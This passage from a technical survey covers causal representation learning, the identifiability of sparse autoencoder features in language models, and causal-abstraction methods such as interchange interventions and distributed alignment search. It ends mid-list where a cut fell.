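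The proof by Ahuja and colleagues begins with reconstruction. If the data come from one latent variable z through a quadratic decoder, and a learned quadratic decoder reconstructs them perfectly from a code ẑ, then ẑ and ẑ² are both at most quadratic in z. If ẑ were quadratic, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear in z. With several latent variables, perfect reconstruction similarly makes each coordinate of the code a linear combination of them plus a constant. The proof then requires one coordinate to stay constant throughout an interventional batch. The other latent variables still vary freely in that batch, and a coordinate that included any of them would vary too, so the constant coordinate must depend only on the target.

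The idea extends to soft interventions, which do not fix a variable's value. In one example, the position of one ball limits where a second ball can be. An intervention removes this limit if it lets the second ball go anywhere in the box, even if some places remain more likely than others. Requiring the code to be free of this limit too partly separates the latent variables.

Soft interventions are weaker evidence about arrows, and Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they do not determine an arrow's direction. Let U₁ be standard normal and let U₂ = U₁ + E, where E is independent standard noise. One intervention adds 1 to U₁, and another adds 1 to the equation for U₂. A rival pair of variables is W₁ = U₂ and W₂ = U₂ − U₁. Since W₂ equals E, W₁ = W₂ + U₁, with U₁ as the noise. The first intervention shifts only the mechanism of W₁, and the second shifts only the mechanism of W₂. The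 rival pair therefore passes the test, even though its arrow runs from the second variable to the first.

A perfect intervention would rule out the rival model. If someone draws U₂ from a standard normal distribution independently of U₁, the variance of W₂ rises from 1 to 2, and the expected value of W₁ given W₂ falls from W₂ to W₂/2, so a single intervention changes both of the rival's mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues keep the soft interventions and instead assume that no linear combination of certain variables can cancel an intervention's effect on its target or on the target's nearest effects. Many nonlinear systems satisfy this assumption. For instance, if the mean of U₂ depends on the square of U₁, changing the variance of U₁ shifts the mean of U₂, and adding a multiple of U₁ can't cancel that shift.

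### Reconstruction stays in the training objective

Several of the new methods are autoencoders, so the 1999 to 2021 proofs are not a reason to abandon reconstruction as a training objective. Brehmer and colleagues train a variational autoencoder that rebuilds both images in each pair. Zhang and colleagues also use a variational autoencoder, and Ahuja and colleagues start by minimising ordinary squared reconstruction error. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch an autoencoder version of their approach, although their experiments use a different generative model. Of the five teams, only Buchholz and colleagues propose a method based on contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell batches apart.

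In their experiments, Ahuja and colleagues included the interventional batches in the reconstruction step from the beginning. On data with polynomial mixing, the average correlation between learned and true latent variables after this step was between 60 and 80 on a scale up to 100. Enforcing the constraint on the same data raised it to between 95 and 100. The interventional data were therefore not enough by themselves, because the reconstruction loss was computed the same way for them as for any other data.

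Brehmer and colleagues compared their model with an autoencoder that received the same images but ignored the pairing. In a two-dimensional test, their model scored 0.99 for disentanglement and the autoencoder scored 0.00. An autoencoder that used the pairs but assumed independent factors scored only 0.35, because one factor influenced the other. On rendered images of objects under coloured light, the three scores were 0.98, 0.38 and 0.57. Their model found the correct arrows in five of the six versions of this data set and added one false arrow in the sixth. These tests had only two or three latent variables. The researchers trained a separate model for each possible graph and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, which would be impractical with many variables.

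These methods still use reconstruction to rule out trivial encoders. An encoder that always outputs 0 would meet the requirement that a coordinate stay constant under an intervention, but it could not rebuild the data. The interventional data and a constraint on how the code may change under intervention together identify the causes.

Conversely, replacing reconstruction with prediction does not help identify causal structure if the data are passive. World models predict how an environment will develop, often given an action. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) sets out when such a forecast gives the effect of an intervention. The actions in the training data must be random, or the model's state must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Every relevant action must also have some chance of occurring in every state. Otherwise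 the forecast is "only a predictive conditional".

Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a person pushing blocks around a table. The person can feel which blocks are stuck and never pushes those, but the camera can't show which ones they are. As in the hospital example, a model trained on the recordings may predict perfectly what follows each of the person's pushes and still be wrong about what would happen if the robot pushed a block at random.

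### Predicting interventions that nobody has tried

Recovering latent variables is mostly useful if it helps with a further task, and Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study one. An experimenter has tried actions A within a limited range and wants to know the average outcome Y of a more extreme action. In their model, the action shifts the latent variables Z, and Z determines both the observed features X and the outcome:

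Z = M₀A + V,  X = g₀(Z),  Y = ℓ(Z) + U

V and U are noise terms that may depend on each other but not on A. The functions g₀ and ℓ can be nonlinear.

Even though the actions are free of confounding, regressing the outcome on the action isn't enough to predict the outcomes of actions outside the training range. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two such models can predict the same average outcome for every action in that range but different outcomes for actions outside it. More data on the same two variables would not show which model is correct.

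The latent variables make it possible to predict the effects of actions that were never tried. Suppose that Z = A + V and that the experimenter has tried only actions between −1 and 1. An action of 3 would put Z around 3. The noise V sometimes pushed Z that high in training, so the data contain outcomes for such values of Z. The experimenter can average these outcomes, weighting them by how often an action of 3 would produce each value of Z. Because V and U may be related, the method also computes V as Z − M₀A and includes it in the regression, which separates the effect of Z from the effect of the noise.

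When Z is hidden, the encoder has to infer it. Saengkyongam and colleagues add a penalty to an autoencoder's loss that pushes the average code to be a linear function of the action. Under their assumptions, this recovers Z up to an invertible linear transformation and a shift, which they prove is enough to predict the effects of the new actions. The assumptions are strong, because the action's effect on Z must be linear far outside the tested range and the noise must be able to move Z to any value. They tested the method only on synthetic data.

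Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, their recovered model predicts the effects of combining interventions that appeared only separately in training.

### What a robust agent must have learned

These theorems concern what a method can recover from data, whereas *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concerns what a capable agent must already have learned. Richens and Everitt measure the agent's performance by regret, the difference between the expected utility of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. The agent is told how its environment has changed and must act well without retraining. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it.

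They prove that for almost all environments, if an agent acts optimally under each of these changes, its decisions determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect its payoff, including arrows between variables the agent never observes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, and some weak causal links may be undetectable. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

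The proof works by finding the probabilities at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose treating a patient is the better choice after intervention σ₁ and the worse choice after σ₂. We tell the agent that σ₁ happened with probability p and σ₂ otherwise, and vary p. If an optimal agent starts to treat at p = 0.25, the benefit of treatment after σ₁ must be three times the harm after σ₂. Enough of these switching points determine the probabilities and arrows of the whole model.

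Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, and has to work out how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce the symptoms. A doctor who copes well with every such change must know these causal relations.

The theorem shows what someone could infer from the agent's decisions across all the changes. It doesn't show whether the agent's computation contains anything that resembles a causal diagram, or explain how an agent could become so robust. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data fit several causal models, no training method can guarantee robustness to changes for which those models make different predictions. Their result therefore means that the older impossibility proofs also limit what agents can learn to do. The theorem covers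 only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as diagnosis and other kinds of prediction, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to other tasks.

### How many interventions, and on what?

The theorems in the table may require too many experiments to be practical, since each needs at least one intervention on every latent variable to recover them all. Buchholz and colleagues show that fewer would not suffice under their assumptions, and in practice one per variable may not be enough. Ahuja and colleagues tested their method on images of two balls, where the mixing is not a polynomial. The correlation scores were between 33 and 43 with one intervention per latent variable, between 77 and 88 with five, and between 81 and 88 with nine.

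Interventions that change several variables at once can reduce the number of experiments needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that for d latent variables a number of experiments proportional to log d can be enough. For any two latent variables, one experiment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Thirteen experiments can meet this condition for 1,000 variables, because there are 1,716 ways to choose six experiments out of thirteen, so each variable can be changed in a different set of six. The learner does not need to know which variables each experiment changes. Lee and colleagues also bound the errors when data is limited, which most earlier work had not attempted. But they assume all the relationships are linear, and they need an additional change in the noise levels to separate the variables.

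Their result also answers part of a second objection, that real actions rarely change a single variable. A drug may affect several processes in a cell, and moving a lamp changes the highlights, shadows and colours in a photograph. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) summarises related results for linear mixing. When each intervention may affect several unknown targets, perfect interventions can still identify everything up to order and scale, but soft ones leave each latent variable mixed with those upstream of it. Instead of assuming that each intervention changes one variable, these theorems assume that the set of interventions is varied enough. That seems easier to believe, but requiring linear mixing is a serious limitation for anyone who works with images.

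### When does an action count as an intervention?

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, raise a deeper objection. They imagine that Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and that Sofia is sure A causes B. She tells him that intervening on B will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened on A, and should try again. Eventually Omar finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, and Sofia considers her prediction confirmed.

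The prediction could not have failed, because Sofia only accepted actions that left A unchanged. The same conversation could have taken place if B had caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose an action counts as an intervention on B only if it changes B's mechanism as intended and leaves all the model's other mechanisms unchanged. Then every causal model that fits the observational data predicts the effects of interventions correctly, so no experiment can refute it.

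Nor is there an obvious repair. They list four conditions that a rule for interpreting actions should plausibly meet:

- If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- The same action does not count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
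- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count.

Any rule that meets all four is the circular one, so a researcher has to give up at least one of them. One option is to assume that every action is a perfect intervention, or that it changes only one variable. The model is then wrong if an action produces results that don't fit it. Another option is to count only the simplest action that achieves a given change, but the verdict then depends on how the researcher measures simplicity.

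In their example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. A model with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease fits the observational data and predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise a disease score by 0.5. But if a diet raises the total by 1 through LDL, the score rises by 2, and if it does so through HDL, the score falls by 1. A researcher who assumes perfect interventions would reject the model after seeing the LDL result. Under the circular rule, the researcher could keep the model by saying that the diet had intervened on both cholesterol and heart disease.

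The theorems in the table remain mathematically valid despite this, since they assume that the batches came from interventions of the right kind. But Jørgensen and colleagues show that identifying a model does not ensure that it will correctly predict the effects of new actions. In one example, a learner is given an ordinary batch and one perfect intervention on each of two variables, which is enough to identify the model A → B. A new action then gives A the same distribution as the earlier intervention on A. The model predicts an average of 0.5 for B, but the actual average is 1 because the new action also changes B directly, which the learner could not have inferred from the training data.

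I think the best reply is to decide which actions count as interventions before seeing their effects. A medical trial does this when its protocol assigns the drug by random draw. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that people share any such understanding of how to intervene on a variable that a network has extracted from pixels. Saengkyongam and colleagues likewise consider direct interventions on latent variables ill-defined. Their method avoids the problem by predicting only the effects of actions that the experimenter sets and records, much as a researcher who edits a network's activations can state exactly which numbers changed. The drawback is that their model may be wrong about what would happen if someone could change one latent variable by itself.

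## 2023 to 2026: sparse autoencoders on language model activations

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't explain the model one neuron at a time. Since 2023, their main tool for separating the mixed concepts has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs each activation from a few directions. Teams have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and many researchers hoped that the directions would be the units in which the models compute. But an SAE learns from recorded activations, without interventions, so sparsity would have to rule out the alternative codes that interventions ruled out in the theorems of 2022 to 2025.

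### From activations to labelled directions

The code z of an SAE is usually much longer than the activation h. With ĥ for the rebuilt activation, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the encoder and decoder as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. In the simplest version, the function σ replaces negative entries with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. If entry 12 of the code is 3, entry 90 is 0.5 and the rest are zero, the rebuilt activation is 3 times direction 12 plus 0.5 times direction 90, plus a constant.

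The classic loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, and α sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Designers fix every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the output by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code.

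Training produces thousands of directions without names. A language model then reads passages in which a direction is active, or "fires", and writes a short label for it. The labels are written after training, so they don't affect the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scores each label by testing whether it separates 100 passages in which the direction fires from 100 in which it doesn't.

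Researchers expected sparsity to help because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference if few features are active at a time. If so, a sparsity penalty would rule out the rotated solutions that were a problem for earlier autoencoders. For example, suppose an activation contains one unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. Its code is (1, 0) in the true coordinates and (0.71, −0.71) in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the rotated one is less sparse, with an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 1.

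### A sparser dictionary can be the wrong one

This argument fails when features tend to occur together. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that half of the activations are a and the other half are a + b. The true dictionary {a, b} has an L1 penalty of 1 for a and 2 for a + b, or 1.5 on average. The dictionary {a, c}, where c = (a + b)/√2, also reconstructs both perfectly, but its penalty is 1 for a and √2 for a + b, or about 1.21 on average. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower loss. No dictionary of unit vectors can do better with perfect reconstruction, because the coefficients can't sum to less than the length of the vector they reconstruct. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would have the same problem, since {a, c} needs only one direction per activation.

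Deleting the second direction from a + b leaves a in the true dictionary but nothing in the wrong one, so a researcher who took c to represent b would remove a by accident. In the wrong dictionary, the direction for a is also inactive on half of the activations that contain a. Researchers call this failure feature absorption, and it occurs in SAEs trained on real language models. For example, Paulo and Belrose describe a direction for words that start with L, which may not fire on "lion" because a more specific direction for that word fires instead.

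More data of the same kind would not help. If b also occurred alone, so that a, b and a + b each made up a third of the activations, {a, c} could no longer reconstruct them all, because no positive combination of a and c produces b. But a three-entry dictionary {a, b, c} would have an average penalty of 1.14, compared with 1.33 for {a, b}. The penalty therefore identifies the right dictionary only if the designer has also chosen the right number of entries, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

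### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

In the first version of this example, every successful training run with a two-entry dictionary would find {a, c}, so the runs would all agree and all be wrong. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives agreement and correctness separate names. A model is statistically identifiable if all its best solutions give the same representation, apart from a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Both definitions allow a small error ε.

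They prove statistical results for many kinds of network, including masked autoencoders, which rebuild the hidden parts of an input from the visible parts. The main condition is that the decoder roughly preserves distances, so that equal steps in the code produce about equal changes in the output. If the ideal output is also unique, codes from different runs agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error that shrinks as the decoder gets closer to preserving distances exactly. Independent component analysis can remove most of the remaining rotation. In tests on separately trained masked autoencoders, it gave nearly 60 percent of the improvement from the best possible rotation.

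Recovering the true factors also requires assumptions about the world. The factors must be independent and not normally distributed, the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances, and reconstruction must be perfect. A white square sliding across a black screen satisfies the distance condition, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. The distance condition excludes many of the rival factors that Locatello and colleagues constructed, because their construction stretches some regions and squeezes others. On one set of synthetic images, adding independent component analysis to an ordinary autoencoder raised the score from 0.34 to 0.79 on a measure of how well each coordinate isolates one factor. This was a best-case result, because the team used the known factors to choose the training settings.

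An SAE can't fully satisfy the distance condition. Its decoder might map codes of 4,096 numbers to activations of only 768 numbers, so many different codes must give the same output. A guarantee for SAEs therefore has to rely on only sparse codes occurring.

### When does an SAE recover the true features?

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified SAE that has no constant terms or L1 penalty and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. In one example, a network represents three features with two numbers. The first feature has its own direction, while the second and third have opposite directions. If the features' true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The best SAE of this kind estimates the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

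That code reconstructs the activation exactly, yet the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. Better training could not fix this, because the activation contains only the difference between 1.0 and 0.8.

Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers all the features in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, because activations then almost never contain two features at once and there is nothing to cancel. The proof also requires that no two feature directions point partly the same way and that the dictionary has at least as many entries as there are features. They prove that the solution is unique only when the number of entries equals the number of features.

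Language model activations probably don't come close to this limit. Typical experiments allow 40 or 64 active directions per activation. Designers choose these numbers, which are not counts of true features, but an SAE with one active direction would reconstruct activations very poorly if the activations combine many features.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow many active directions and prove a weaker result, that two trained SAEs will nearly agree. They first show that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still represent an activation with different directions. Suppose the dictionary contains a, b, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The activation a + 0.5b combines the first two directions, but it also equals about 1.06 times the third plus 0.35 times the fourth. Two encoders could therefore each reconstruct it perfectly from two directions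 and have no active direction in common.

Their theorem guarantees that both dictionaries and codes nearly match, up to order and sign, under four conditions:

- Both SAEs have a reconstruction error below some small ε on essentially every activation, and not merely on average.
- The directions that any two activations use between them are close to perpendicular. Formally, (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z built from those directions, where D is the dictionary.
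- Directions occur in varied company. For each direction, two activations sometimes share it and nothing else. For each pair of directions, one sometimes appears in one activation and the other in a second, with no direction in common.
- Whenever a set of directions is active, their strengths vary freely instead of moving together along a fixed curve or surface.

If the other quantities are held fixed, the mismatch shrinks to zero as ε does. The third condition fails for the true dictionary {a, b} in the earlier example, because b never appears without a. Many pairs of concepts in language may be related in the same way. For example, a text about lions is always a text about animals.

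The first condition also looks doubtful for real activations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, after scaling them to length 1. They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with three modified versions, each adding one change to the previous version. The first change allows negative entries, the second adds a penalty that keeps directions nearly perpendicular, and the third replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. To measure agreement between two runs, they divided the number of directions active in both codes by the number active in either.

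| SAE on Pythia-160M | Squared reconstruction error | Overlap of active directions between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| With perpendicularity penalty | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.38 |

Even the best reconstruction missed about 15 percent of the activations' squared length. The SAE version with the lowest error also had the least agreement between runs, so choosing by reconstruction error would have selected the least stable one. On synthetic data made from random directions, the five-step version had an overlap of 0.997 and an error of 0.001. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that it agreed poorly on real activations because it is hard to train.

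### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose had already measured this instability. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 directions each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then used an algorithm to pair each direction in the first SAE with one in the second, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a direction as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0). Only 42 percent of the directions were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 directions on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were.

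Training more SAEs reduced the share of directions without a counterpart only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the directions in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs. Some of the unshared directions still had sensible labels. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same direction.

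Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to training runs that converge to different local optima. A perfect training algorithm might have found a single best dictionary, so these results don't prove that the SAE loss has many equally good solutions. But researchers use the SAEs they can train, and the example with a and b shows that even the best dictionary could be wrong.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 directions, on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, about 75 percent of the directions in one SAE reappeared in another. Their test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because only the decoder directions had to match. Most directions reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

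Gerasimov and colleagues deleted stable and unstable directions from the code. They deleted four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Deleting the stable ones still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The labels of unstable directions tended to describe surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

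The unstable directions occupied a region with fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and this region was similar from one seed to the next, so they were not simply noise. Different SAEs apparently found the same region but divided it along different axes, which is the old rotation problem confined to part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic features packed into few dimensions. They also built new SAEs from stable directions pooled across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, so improving stability need not make reconstruction worse.

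### Good scores on networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to train SAEs on networks that have no learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of many sizes whose weights they had randomised in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs on random networks had reconstruction and label scores similar to those of SAEs on trained networks.

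A random network still receives real text, so its activations depend on the words in that text. A direction that fires on a certain word could be labelled accurately even though the network has learned nothing about the word. Such a direction would capture structure in the world, namely in the text, but no learned computation. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include randomised networks as a baseline and measure how abstract the labelled features are. Their result does not rule out that SAEs find learned features in trained networks, but high average scores cannot establish that they do.

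### Directions that match a concept but do nothing

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) intervened on SAE directions in small, two-layer language models trained on artificial grammars, where the correct concepts are known. One grammar produced matched brackets, another arithmetic expressions, and a third simple English sentences. More than 99 percent of the models' output was grammatical.

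SAEs on these models found directions that matched central concepts. In the arithmetic model, one direction was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. If the model used this direction as a counter, forcing it to a high value should have made the model stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues fixed it at its maximum, zero and the negative of its maximum on sequences that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions. The model always generated the number of expressions the sequence needed. Changing the adjective direction in the English model also had essentially no visible effect.

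These null results show that the single direction didn't control the behaviour. The network may still have used the concept, since other directions in the code could have carried the same information.

Menon and colleagues then added an intervention to the training. They took two similar words from a sequence, with codes l₁ and l₂, and replaced the first code with a blend, λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂. The new loss term penalised any difference between the network's output for the blended code and the same blend of its two original outputs. The resulting SAEs had directions for adjectives, verbs and adverbs with predictable effects. For example, strengthening the adjective direction made nouns more likely to come next, as the grammar requires.

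The method found no such directions for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, or in the other two grammars. Menon and colleagues think this is because the loss term rewards directions with a nearly linear effect on the output. In this grammar, the options after an adjective are always the same, but the options after a noun depend on the noun's role in the sentence, which the network must infer from earlier words. Strong edits also made many sentences ungrammatical. The interventions helped only with the nearly linear effects that the loss term assumed.

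*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether a dictionary direction that almost perfectly matches a true feature always fires when that feature is present. It used a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A well-trained SAE learned a direction matching each of the 22 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of these directions, both with similarities above 0.999, never fired in 500 trials with the feature present, so deleting them changed nothing.

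Bal states in the abstract that up to 77 percent of the features that pass the 0.90 bar are "causally inert" in this way. That figure is 17 of all 22 matches in a deliberately degraded SAE, some of which were below the bar. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter controls on randomness, 18 features passed the bar in the degraded SAE, and three of them were inert. The rate in the well-trained SAE was two in 22, the same as in the first experiment.

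The inert matches in the repeat run had the same cause as the vanishing feature in the example by Cui and colleagues. The toy network had stored features in pairs, as opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one dictionary direction for each line, and because its code can't be negative, that direction fired for the first feature and never for the second. Bal could still steer the second feature by pushing backwards along the direction, and in one case this changed the feature about 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. A direction can be useless for monitoring a feature but very effective for controlling it, so researchers need to test the two uses separately.

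Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts whose directions had to be estimated from example prompts. Only seven concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of them was inert. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common this is in real language models.

### Editing whole blocks

One possible remedy for the unstable directions in GPT-2 is to edit a whole region at once, if SAEs agree on the region but not on the axes within it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that this works in principle when each concept corresponds to its own block of coordinates. Setting a whole block then has the same effects after any invertible scrambling within the blocks, provided that the researcher translates the edit into the new coordinates. This is not guaranteed in general when the scrambling mixes blocks.

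They illustrated the theorem with additive autoencoders, which decode each block separately and add the results. These are not SAEs, and the data were synthetic, with two pairs of hidden factors. They trained a reference model and ten others, then discarded six of the ten for poor reconstruction. The remaining five models had almost equal reconstruction errors, between 0.0073 and 0.0079. They then changed one factor by editing a block in the reference model, translated the edit for the other four, and compared each model's output with the data the true process would have produced. The error was about 0.0074 in the reference model and between 0.0093 and 0.0119 in the others.

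Zaghw and colleagues regard this as successful transfer, and the errors are small. But the errors after an edit were up to 61 percent higher than the reference model's, while the reconstruction errors differed by less than 9 percent. Some of the increase may come from the linear maps that translated the edits. The setting was also favourable, because the decoder had the same additive form as the process that generated the data, and the team used labelled examples to identify which block held which concept. Nobody has shown that the blocks in a language model are as easy to find.

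### Do SAEs need to be unique to be useful?

Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about SAEs often go beyond the evidence. Sparsity and low reconstruction error show that a dictionary describes the activations compactly, and a good label score shows that the label predicts when a direction fires. Both kinds of evidence are observational, the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Researchers nevertheless cite them to say that the network "represents" a concept, which suggests that the concept has a definite role in the computation.

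Joshi and colleagues surveyed 50 interpretability papers to see how common such gaps are. They compared the causal level of each claim with the level that its method could support, and found that 99 of 185 claims could be read as going beyond the evidence. Language models rated the claims, and when the team reran the main model through an automated procedure with a fixed prompt, the share fell from 53.5 to 41.9 percent. The ratings also depend on how one reads words like "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues say that they measured how the field words its claims and did not show that the field's findings are wrong.

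One reply, suggested by Paulo and Belrose, is to treat an SAE's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", which need not be the only one. Maps of a city by postcode and by school district can both be useful without either being the true division. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues would judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks, not by reconstruction, sparsity or label scores. Predicting how a model will behave is one such task, and researchers tested SAEs on it in 2026.

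Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task tells us about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would fail in those situations. They cite evidence that classifiers built on SAE features lose accuracy when the data change. The disagreement is partly about what SAEs are used for. Uniqueness matters little to someone who uses an SAE to generate hypotheses and then tests each one by intervening. It matters far more if a safety case relies on having found *all* the directions for deception, since an SAE trained with another seed might reveal a direction that the first one missed.

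### Learning from differences

In 2025, Joshi and others introduced sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which train on differences between activations rather than on single activations. Each difference comes from a pair of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts, and the SSAE represents it with a sparse code. Joshi and others report a guarantee that, if the differences are varied enough, this method identifies the concepts that change, up to order and scale. It doesn't require labels for the concepts or knowledge of how many there are.

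The example with a and b shows why differences can help. The difference between an activation a + b and an activation a is b. The true dictionary reconstructs b with one entry, for an L1 penalty of 1. The misleading dictionary {a, c} needs √2c − a, for a penalty of 2.41, so the sparsity penalty now favours the true dictionary. The differences still don't identify a, because every activation contains the same amount of it.

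The method resembles the weak supervision that helped autoencoders separate factors in images, and has the same main weakness. The pairs don't have to come from an experiment, so two concepts may always change together. For example, if every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, an SSAE cannot separate the two.

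## 2023 to November 2026: fitting causal models by intervening inside a network

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder first describe a network's activations, then test whether changing the features they found has predictable effects. In other methods, a researcher starts by proposing a small algorithm that the network might be running and works out what the algorithm predicts for many interventions. The researcher then searches, without using reconstruction error, for parts of the network that respond as predicted.

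### Swapping values between two inputs

The theory behind this approach is causal abstraction. It treats the network as a structural causal model and compares it with a smaller, high-level one whose variables people can understand. An alignment map links each high-level variable to a part of the network. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable always has the same effect on the output as intervening on the matching part.

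Three high-level models could describe the network that adds three numbers, here a, b and c. One computes a + b first and then adds c. The other two start with b + c and a + c. All three give the right answer for every input, so inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish them.

Patching can show which sum a part of the network holds. In this setting, researchers call it an interchange intervention. They copy the part's value from the run on a source input into the run on a base input. With 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14 if the copied part holds a + b, 1 + 11 = 12 if it holds b + c, and 3 + 10 = 13 if it holds a + c.

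The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score badly. Researchers who can retrain the network can include such swaps in its training to push it towards the algorithm they want.

Each swap tests an algorithm and a location together. If the output is 12, either one may be wrong, so the researcher can keep the algorithm and try another location.

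### Learning what to swap

The right place may not be a single neuron. Suppose two neurons store the partial sum S = a + b and the third number c in a rotated form:

h₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c,  h₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c

The activation is (0.2, 6.4) for the base input and (3.6, 10.2) for the source input. If the rest of the network computes S + c, swapping only the first neuron gives an output of 9.68, and swapping only the second gives 14.32. To get 14, the researcher has to swap S, the component of the activation along the direction (0.8, 0.6).

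Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such directions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the edited activation as

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A h_base + D A h_source]

The matrix A, usually a rotation, changes the coordinates. D selects the coordinates to copy from the source, I − D keeps the rest from the base, and A⁻¹ changes the coordinates back. The high-level model gives the correct output for each swap, such as 14. Training adjusts A to raise the probability the network assigns to that output, without changing the network's weights. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

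DAS therefore learns from interventions, but it also selects them, much as Sofia chose which of Omar's actions to accept in the dialogue by Jørgensen and colleagues. So a high score is informative only if the search could have failed to find one.

### With a free choice of map, the search cannot fail

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

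- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
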